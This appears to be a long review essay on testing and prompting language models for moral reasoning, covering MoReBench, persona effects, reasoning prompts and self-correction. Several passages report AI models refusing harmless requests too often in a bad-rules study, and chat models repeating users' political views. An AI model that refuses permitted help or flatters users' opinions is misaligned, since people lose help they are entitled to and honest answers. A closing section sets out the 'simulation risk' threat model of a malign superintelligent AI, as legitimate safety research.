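Experts can judge the reasoning instead. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people trained in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote checklists for 1,000 dilemmas. Some are everyday dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend cooked. In others, an AI system must decide how to act, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

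Each checklist, or rubric, has at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about that dilemma, and the checklists contain 23,018 criteria in all. An expert gave each criterion a weight from −3, for a serious fault, to 3, for something essential. An AI judge, GPT-OSS-120B, marks whether a model's reasoning meets each criterion. A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and commits none of the faults.

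The models' results looked poor, with leading ones typically scoring between 60 and 75. Larger models didn't reliably do better than smaller ones, and scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science didn't predict scores on this one. *MoReBench* concludes that the best models' moral reasoning is lacking and skewed toward certain theories, particularly utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

Nobody knows what score a good human analysis would get. Experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, and the ones they meant to be good averaged 0.53. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the experts did worse than the models. But the formula printed in the paper gives scores from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 means getting about 77% of the weighted criteria right, slightly more than the best models.

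A high checklist score isn't evidence that the answer is right. In the same check, a second group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions on the same 30 dilemmas and averaged 0.55, which is not significantly different from the first group's average. *MoReBench* counts this as a strength, because a dilemma can have more than one defensible answer. But a careful defender of caning who discussed the pupil's pain, the alternatives and the parents' wishes might score as high as a reformer.

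### Zhu and Lazar's reassessment

Zhu and Lazar argued in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026) that the low scores came largely from the way *MoReBench* tested the models. The experts listed everything a good analysis might include, while the models wrote analyses. A good analysis selects some considerations and builds an argument from them, so a model that leaves one out may still be able to identify it.

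Zhu and Lazar first gave models the experts' task. Each model wrote checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, and the AI judge decided how much of the experts' checklists the model's checklists covered.

| Model | Score for its analyses | Share of the experts' checklists its own checklists covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
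| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |

So the models knew about most of the considerations they had left out. But Mistral 7B, a small, old model, covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge. It could also mean that the task is easy, since a long list of sensible points about any dilemma will include many of the experts' points.

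Next, they looked for points that only one side had made. They counted a point only if it had no close match in wording on the other side, according to a similarity measure, and GPT-5.4 also listed it as missing there after reading both checklists. To be fair to the experts, they used the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most points of their own. Across 11 models, they counted 5,748 points made only by the models and 2,542 made only by the experts, a ratio of 2.26.

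Around four-fifths of the surplus is about how to reason: framing the problem, taking practical steps or admitting uncertainty. Zhu and Lazar accept that some people wouldn't call these moral considerations. The experts had slightly more points of their own about consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878), but the models had more about duties and rights (397 against 237). The models also more often raised humiliation or shame, which someone advising a school that uses the cane would want to hear about. They did so 47 times when the experts hadn't, and the reverse happened only 4 times.

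Finally, Zhu and Lazar asked why the models' analyses had scored so low. They found 5,181 cases in which an expert and a model had each written a criterion, and the two made much the same point. They then had the AI judge apply both to the same response. Responses met the expert's version 81.4% of the time and the model's 89.4%. The experts often demanded more, for example by adding a word like "honestly" or asking for something both "suitable and humane".

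*MoReBench* had told its experts to write criteria that most good responses would meet. GPT-5.4 went through 11,450 of these criteria and proposed changes to those that seemed too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process rewrote 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, with each model gaining 16.8 to 20.8 points.

The reassessment makes a good case that the original scores didn't show ignorance of moral considerations, but the case that models weigh those considerations well is weaker. Relaxing a test's criteria makes it easier, and a word like "humane" may be the most important part of a criterion. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the new version barely separates a weak model from a strong one. AI models also did the rewriting, reviewing and judging. Zhu and Lazar limit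 their claim to structured dilemmas and say their method can't test whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons. This limit matters because Kasat and colleagues report that the two sometimes don't match.

### Newer tests

*Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (Lazar, July 2026) describes further work by the same group, including a larger version of the experiment on irrelevant detail. The researchers generated more than 4,000 scenarios, covering many kinds of moral concern and social setting, and kept 1,000. Models listed the morally relevant features of each scenario, then did so again after the researchers added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat or other distractions. Recent models gave much the same lists both times, though a tiny model with half a billion parameters did badly.

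This suggests that irrelevant detail is no longer much of a problem for current models, at least in written scenarios. But the test compares a model's second list with its first, so a model that overlooked the same wrong both times would pass.

Another of the group's tests is directly relevant to next-token prediction because it includes a base model. The researchers wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each running from a less desirable outcome to a more desirable one. As a hypothetical example, a set might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. Models repeatedly chose between a statement from a set and an unrelated statement. If a model has stable preferences, it should choose the statement from the set more often as the outcome improves. The best assistants scored between 70% and 80% for this consistency, while GLM 4.5 Base, which has had no post-training, scored 10%.

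We would expect this if a base model imitates many authors and an assistant mostly imitates one character. Lazar suspects that an assistant's preferences are steadiest on subjects close to its post-training and become more like a base model's on unfamiliar ones, but the group hasn't yet tested this.

Lazar thinks current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Joshua May, a philosopher who helped write a 2026 Nature article on testing models' ethics, is more cautious. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, the article distinguishes moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. May doesn't believe current models have moral competence. The article recommends testing models on strange cases that nobody has written about, and changing details to see whether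 the answer changes only when it should. For example, a model's judgment of a lie to a spouse should usually change if the lie is about a surprise party, but not if somebody tells it on a Monday.

The claim that next-token prediction caps models at average human moral views is about the quality of their judgments, so a model could disprove it by judging better than the average person, even if it lacked moral competence. Competence still matters for unfamiliar questions, where a model that has only learned what good answers look like has nothing to copy.

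### What these tests can't detect

Together, the studies are decent evidence that assistants can equal or beat an average person's advice on familiar dilemmas. That counts against the cap claim as a description of assistants' usual answers, but assistants wouldn't need unusual insight to do this. A model that gives the most common reasons in its corpus leaves out many errors that only a few writers made, as the chess model did. Post-training may also explain part of the advantage.

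The experiment on irrelevant detail can't catch moral errors that the assessors share. Suppose somebody had run it in 1900 with a story about two teachers quarrelling over a timetable, which mentions in passing that one of them has just caned a boy for being late. A reformer would have said that the caning mattered more than the quarrel. Most assessors of the time would have thought the caning irrelevant and marked the reformer down for dwelling on it. Assessors today can likewise reward a model only for noticing what they already think matters.

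Expert checklists have a milder form of the same problem. Philosophers notice some things that most people don't, but a model gets no credit for a consideration that no expert listed. Zhu and Lazar did count the points that only models made, but their method could show only that the experts' checklists lacked those points, not that the points were right. Lazar's group also looks for answers that are well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. That is reasonable for an assistant that serves people who disagree with each other, but it would have ruled out an abolitionist's answers in South Carolina in 1850.

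The closest Lazar's group comes to testing for blind spots is a study of bad rules. The researchers collected cases from online forums in which people wanted help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, and generated more from them. Helping would have harmed nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect, while xAI's Grok seldom refused in either case. Claude and Gemini distinguished the two kinds of case better, but they also refused too often. Lazar blames post-training, which rewards obedience to rules. A model may well recognise that a rule is unjust and still refuse to help break it. The test also uses rules that the researchers already considered bad, so it can't show whether a model would object to a rule that nearly everyone accepts.

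Questions on which an informed minority disagrees with most people are more promising. Factory farming is one, since most people eat its products while many philosophers who have studied the subject condemn it. But a model that condemns it may just be repeating those philosophers, whose arguments have been in print for decades. Its answer may also depend heavily on post-training, as *Helpfulness Hurts* found in a test on the treatment of animals.

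A more informative test would be whether a model raises a moral concern when nobody asks about it. A researcher could describe two brothers arguing over how to divide the profits of a chicken farm, mention how the chickens live, and ask only what would be fair to the brothers. A model that brought up the chickens would be raising a concern that many readers would miss. But the researcher has to know about a possible wrong to put it in the story, so this method can test for most people's blind spots but not for those the researcher shares.

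## Can prompting draw out better than typical moral judgment?

In most of the studies described so far, researchers asked models plain questions, which shows what moral views the models usually express. A researcher has to try other prompts to find the best view a model can express.

A prompt can improve an answer by changing which kind of author the model imitates, for example by naming a wise author or opening with a high-quality passage. It can also get the model to write out facts and arguments, which then affect the verdict. Asking for reasons, setting out each person's side and comparing parallel cases mainly work in this second way.

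### One question, four prompts

Suppose someone gives a base model trained on text from before 1931 a story about a schoolmaster who caned a ten-year-old boy for coming late, though the boy had been nursing his sick sister. The model then has to continue a text about whether the master did wrong. The table illustrates how four prompts should affect the continuation, and its examples are not actual model output.

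| Text added to the story | What it should change | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The wisest headmaster in England heard of the case and said that" | The verdict moves towards the views of men whom writers of the time called wise, which may favour the master | The word "wisest" makes some authors and characters likelier than others |
| Three pages of a careful essay on prisons, placed before the story | The model weighs the boy's excuse more often | Hundreds of small cues point to a careful author, and none of them mentions caning |
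| "First set down what the boy, his mother and the master would each say" | The verdict comes after an account of the boy's fear and his reason for being late | The model predicts the verdict partly from what it has just written |
| "Suppose the master had been late for the same reason, and the head had caned him. Judge both cases" | The model condemns both canings, or gives a reason for treating the boy differently | Few authors would accept caning the master, and people who judge similar cases differently usually explain why |

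The essay is probably a better prompt than the wise headmaster, because it shows careful thought instead of relying on a label. Models respond to the quality of the text they are given. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) note in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that a model given badly written code tends to continue it with more bad code, even if the user wants good code. Karvonen's chess network likewise played worse after random opening moves.

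The prompt about the boy, his mother and the master depends on what the model predicts they would say. School stories of the period are full of boys who take a caning without complaint, so the model may have the boy say he deserved it. The comparison with the master can also fail, because the model can justify treating the two differently with a reason easily found in the corpus, that the boy is a child. But once the model states that reason, a reader can ask why being a child makes it acceptable to hit someone for being late.

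### Expert roles and accuracy

The best evidence about naming an expert in a prompt comes from questions with answer keys. Andreas described how attributing answers to a careful "Professor Smith" made an older model much more truthful, but recent studies of assistants find smaller and less reliable effects. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested models from four families on 2,410 factual questions and found that giving them a persona, or role to play, didn't make their answers more accurate.

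Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject helped, or made no significant difference, on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. In the worst case, Gemma-2-27B in the role of an expert in a very narrow field did significantly worse on 22% of the tasks and better on half as many.

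Giving a model an irrelevant personal detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered its accuracy substantially, by almost 30 percentage points in the most extreme case. The researchers scored each model by its worst result among twelve names or six colours, so the typical effect was smaller. Still, adding a name, home town or favourite colour to a prompt that describes a wise person may make the answers worse.

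Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found more harm. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it badly wrong when told to act as a mathematician. Expert personas did improve the tone and format of some kinds of writing. A "safety monitor" persona also raised a model's refusal rate for malicious requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model rely on skills from post-training, such as following instructions, and interferes with recalling what it learned in pretraining.

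The results may also be weak because an assistant already plays a competent character, so calling it an expert adds little. A base model imitates a mixture of authors, and naming an expert can narrow that mixture a great deal. If this is right, studies of assistants underestimate what a persona can do for a base model.

Asking a model to answer moral questions as an expert might improve the style of its answers without improving its judgment. Kasat and colleagues report that telling models to answer as a moral philosopher barely changed the kind of reasons they gave.

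### Different characters, different values

Giving a model a role changes its moral answers, whether or not it improves them. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and asked them questions about facts, beliefs and values, among other things. The answers varied more across personas than across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", so wording alone doesn't explain the effect.

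Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 assistants answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters, rating each item from 0 to 5. The standard deviation between characters was about 0.7 to 1 point on a typical item, and similar in every family of models. Models differed much more in how consistently they answered as the same character, by a factor of about 33. They infer that post-training determines this consistency, while the ability to take on different moral characters comes mainly from pretraining. That fits the idea that predicting text teaches a model to represent many kinds of author, but they tested no base models to confirm it.

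In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) found something similar in four early models, one of which, OPT-30B, had been trained only on next-token prediction. Simmons gave the models 3,000 scenarios, told them whether the act was moral or immoral, and had them explain why as a liberal or as a conservative. Simmons then counted words associated with each of five moral concerns. The models' word choices differed in the direction expected from American liberals and conservatives in 49 of 60 comparisons, and the differences in the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point.

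The prompts supplied the verdict, and the models wrote justifications for it. They could give liberal reasons why an act was wrong and, in response to the next prompt, liberal reasons why it was fine. A fluent argument in a reformer's voice is therefore weak evidence that the model would have reached the reformer's conclusion by itself. Counting words is also a crude measure, since it treats "loyalty is no excuse" as an appeal to loyalty.

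Naming a value or a theory in the prompt can change the verdict too. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested models on trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. With a one-sentence utilitarian slogan in the prompt, models chose the sacrifice 82% of the time on average. With prompts about family or the law, they did so less than 45% of the time. Prompts that set out moral duties produced the most contradictions, with 14% of answers conflicting with the model's own explanation.

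Telling a model to prioritize a value doesn't always have the effect the value's name suggests. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), models told to prioritize avoiding harm donated 39% less than models told to prioritize loyalty. Small changes in wording also matter. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) traced GPT-4o's apparent reluctance to sacrifice one person for several to the wording "Should I?", which triggered safety refusals. With other wordings, such as "Is it morally permissible?", all four OpenAI models in the study gave mostly utilitarian answers. A researcher who tries only one persona with one wording can therefore easily mistake an effect of the prompt for a moral view.

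### Reasons before the verdict

When a model writes its reasons before its verdict, rather than afterward, when they can only defend it, the reasons become part of the text from which it predicts the verdict. Writing them out also gives the model more computation before it reaches the verdict.

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) measured the benefit with 12 open models and four sets of moral scenarios, each with two possible verdicts. The table shows how much accuracy rose compared with asking for the verdict alone.

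| Prompt | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Give reasons, then a verdict | 3.6 |
| Reason with a list of human values and the ethics of care, which stresses empathy and relationships | 3.7 |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 |

So the theory added almost nothing to asking for reasons, even though Chakraborty and colleagues had picked that combination as the best of 32 pairs of value systems and ethical theories. Reasoning from basic premises helped more, and considering each affected person also did well in a smaller test on two models. The researchers chose the winning prompts on the same scenarios they used for the final comparison, so the gains would probably be a little smaller on new scenarios.

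Accuracy here means agreement with the labels that came with the scenarios. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar earlier result, in which a step-by-step prompt from 2022 helped a model predict people's judgments about breaking rules better than ordinary prompts did. Both results show that reasoning helps a model match accepted answers, which may be wrong.

Newer models can reason before answering without a special prompt, and users can often switch this on or off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the two settings in five models on 100 scenarios. Switching reasoning on changed a model's usual verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios. It more often changed the ethical theory the model claimed to be using, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. The average length of the reasoning ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose verdicts were among the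 steadiest, to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without reasoning, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed, and this rose to 6.7 with reasoning. Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, so some increase was likely by chance. The models may also have been converging on a mistake, which the study can't rule out because it has no answer key.

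Healthcare cases raise the same difficulty. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models left the choice between patients to chance 88.0% of the time with reasoning switched on, up from 81.5% without it. Most of that change came from two of the seven model families. People will disagree about whether the change is an improvement, because some think a lottery is the fairest way to choose and others think a patient's need or conduct should decide.

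Reasoning can also bring a model's choices closer to its own moral judgments. *Principled Under Pressure* had models think about what was at stake before choosing whether to break a moral rule for some benefit. They were less likely to break it than when they restated the situation at equal length. For the OLMo-3 assistant, just naming the rule had about a third of the effect, even though the length limit cut off its reasoning in 92% of cases. But if a model's own judgment is conventional, this method makes its choices more conventional too.

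### Every side of the case, and the sides swapped

A prompt can direct a model's reasoning towards people it would otherwise ignore. *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024) had models imagine how a decision would affect each person involved, and reports a significant improvement in moral reasoning. This is different from giving the model a role. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025) distinguishes describing another person's view in the third person from speaking as that person. For the caned boy, describing is probably safer, because a model that writes as the master may stay in that role and give the master's verdict, while one that describes the master's view can go on to describe the boy's.

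Changing details about the parties in a case tests whether a verdict depends on something it shouldn't. Madur included ten cases in three versions each, which differed only in details such as race, religion or occupation. With reasoning, the number of cases with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5. With so few cases, these changes could easily be due to chance. Some of the details, such as age and criminal history, can also be good reasons for a different verdict.

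A model can pass the role-swapping test by being equally harsh to everyone. If it accepts caning the master as well as the boy, it is consistent but arguably worse. Swapping also works badly for victims with no obvious counterpart, such as chickens on a factory farm, because swapping a farmer with a chicken requires first assuming that the chicken's interests count.

### Telling a model to correct itself

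A more direct method is to name the fault and tell the model to avoid it. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tried this on Anthropic assistants of up to 175 billion parameters. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather were trying to book a taxi on a phone, and the model had to say which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The text gave no evidence either way, so naming the grandfather meant relying on a stereotype. Telling the largest model to avoid bias, and to think first about how to do so, cut its bias score by 84%. But the right answer to questions like this is always that nobody can tell, so a model can do well just by declining to choose more often.

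In a second test, models decided whether to admit a student to a law class, and the researchers changed only the student's race. Without instructions, the largest model favoured white students by 3 percentage points. When told to ignore race and given time to reason, it favoured Black students by 7 points. Ganguli and colleagues say favouring Black students might be desirable where a decision is meant to make up for past injustice and the law allows it, so asking the model to be fair did not settle which outcome would be fair.

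They never defined bias for the models. They point out that the training text contains many examples of prejudice and perhaps fewer of people noticing and correcting it, and that a model can learn to do both. This is good evidence that a prompt can bring out a less common and better way of thinking. But by 2023, people had written a great deal about stereotypes and how to avoid them. A model trained on text from 1850 would have much less to draw on if told to avoid bias against children.

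Ganguli and colleagues thought moral self-correction required about 22 billion parameters, which *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes. Other later studies give reasons to expect less from self-correction. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that repeating the instruction activates moral concepts in the model until its performance levels off. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied six models and found that self-correction prompts shift a model's activations in a consistent direction. Adding the shift directly, as Karvonen did with chess skill, sometimes changed behaviour more than the prompt did. Both findings suggest that the instruction selects something the model already learned rather than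 starting a new inquiry.

The improvement from prompting can be shallow. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, argue that models can recognise an immoral answer but struggle to identify what makes it immoral, and rely on shortcuts when they revise it. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) adds that models make poor use of outside feedback.

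### Arguing instead of voting

A user can also ask a model the same question several times and combine the answers. Taking a majority vote favours the most common view, much as a low temperature does. Suppose a model condemns caning in 30% of its answers. Five answers will include at least one condemnation 83% of the time, but condemnation will win the vote only 16% of the time. If the user instead asks the model to compare the arguments in the five answers and resolve any conflict, the model will usually have a case against caning to consider. Whether that case prevails will depend on its merits and on the model's ability to recognise the better argument.

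Several copies of a model can also argue with each other. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) notes that this has done better than a single model on some coding and mathematics tasks, where results can be checked. For ethics, it had a panel of characters, each based on a different moral view, debate which patients should get a ventilator. The aim was to show how the choice of characters affects the outcome, which is also a reason not to treat the panel's decision as neutral.

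Groups of models may also agree too readily. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) cites research in which models converged more strongly than groups of people did. If four characters accept caning and the fifth gives in after one round, the debate has produced the same result as a vote while using more computation. A user can reduce this risk by keeping the dissenting argument in the text until someone has answered it.

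### Labelling quality during training

A prompt about quality relies on cues that happen to be in the corpus. Developers can add their own cues by labelling the text before training. Korbak and colleagues had a program score each sentence for how offensive it was, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence, and after training the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker. Its output had an average offensiveness score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained the ordinary way.

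Labelling the bad sentences lets the model learn what offensive people say without saying it by default. Deleting them would have been simpler, but the model would have learned nothing from them. Labelling from the start also worked much better than ordinary training followed by a shorter period of training with labels. The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters, but Google later labelled part of the training text of PaLM 2, its larger 2023 language model, for offensiveness in a similar way.

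In principle, the markers could record how good an author's moral reasoning is, and a user could then ask for the best. The result would depend on who applied the markers. In the earlier example with 5% reformers, a perfect predictor condemns the practice 14% of the time without context. If the labellers mark only the reformers' text as good, prompting with the "good" marker raises this to 90%. If the labellers share the majority's view and mark a tenth of the reformers' text and half of everyone else's as good, the same prompt lowers it to 11%.

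Even labels for politeness could favor worse moral views. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison announced in 1831 that he would be "as harsh as truth". A program that marks down rude or disrespectful writing would probably have marked down a lot of his, and would have given higher scores to the slaveholders who answered him in measured prose.

### A wise manner

The training corpus often describes people as wise because of how they speak. Sages in stories are old and calm, speak in short sayings, and see some truth on both sides. An angry twenty-year-old woman who accurately describes caning at a school doesn't resemble them. A model asked for a wise answer about caning could therefore give a balanced speech about discipline and mercy that doesn't call for ending the practice.

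The best approach is to ask the model to do what wise people do, without using the word "wise." A prompt can tell it to state the strongest objection to its answer, say which fact would change that answer, and check whether its reason would also excuse something it condemns. A model can still fake these steps, but a reader can more easily judge whether an objection is strong than whether a speaker is wise. The word "wise" also has better associations in modern text than in older text, because modern text includes many accounts of people whom later generations came to admire.

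### Choosing the sage

A user who asks for a utilitarian's answer to a trolley problem has more or less chosen the answer, as has one who asks what a great reformer, or a great defender of tradition, would say about caning. Users can also do this by accident. Simmons cites research in which chat models tended to repeat users' political views back to them, and larger models did so more often. A question that mentions the user's church or party may therefore determine whose moral views the model gives.

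People handle this problem with human advisers by choosing an adviser before they know the advice, and a user can do the same with prompts. They can try several prompts on old questions whose answers they feel sure about, keep the one that does best, and only then use it to ask the disputed question. The old questions still reflect the user's own values, but the new answer can be unwelcome. Someone who admired William Wilberforce for opposing the slave trade would also have had to listen to his views on cruelty to animals, which he helped found a society to prevent in 1824. Prompts that swap the parties or set out every side are safer still, because they don't favor an answer in advance.

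### Asking for more than any author knew

Sutskever's idea of asking a model to predict someone wiser than any real person may also fail because a base model continues a prompt with text that fits the kind of document it probably came from. In real documents, "the greatest work of moral philosophy ever written" mostly introduces an advertisement, a joke or a novel, so a base model may well continue with one of those.

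*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes a more serious version. Asking more of the predicted author means conditioning the model on something less likely, which adds to the risk that it predicts an author nobody should trust. They call this simulation risk, and their main fear is that the predicted author will be a malign superintelligent AI. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that any given text comes from an AI posing as a person. Suppose also that such an AI would write an essay that seems beyond human ability once in 100 attempts, and a person once in ten million. Given such an essay, the model should assign a 99% probability that an AI wrote it, and it will continue the essay with what that AI would be likely to write. The argument applies best to pure predictors, because post-training gives an assistant a fixed character to answer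 as.

The best way to avoid making the model imagine a superhuman author is to ask for a series of steps that ordinary authors could have written. For caning, a user could ask in turn about the principle against flogging sailors, the inspectors' reports and each reason for exempting pupils from that principle. Somebody still has to check the steps, and a small chance of error in each one adds up. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 36%.
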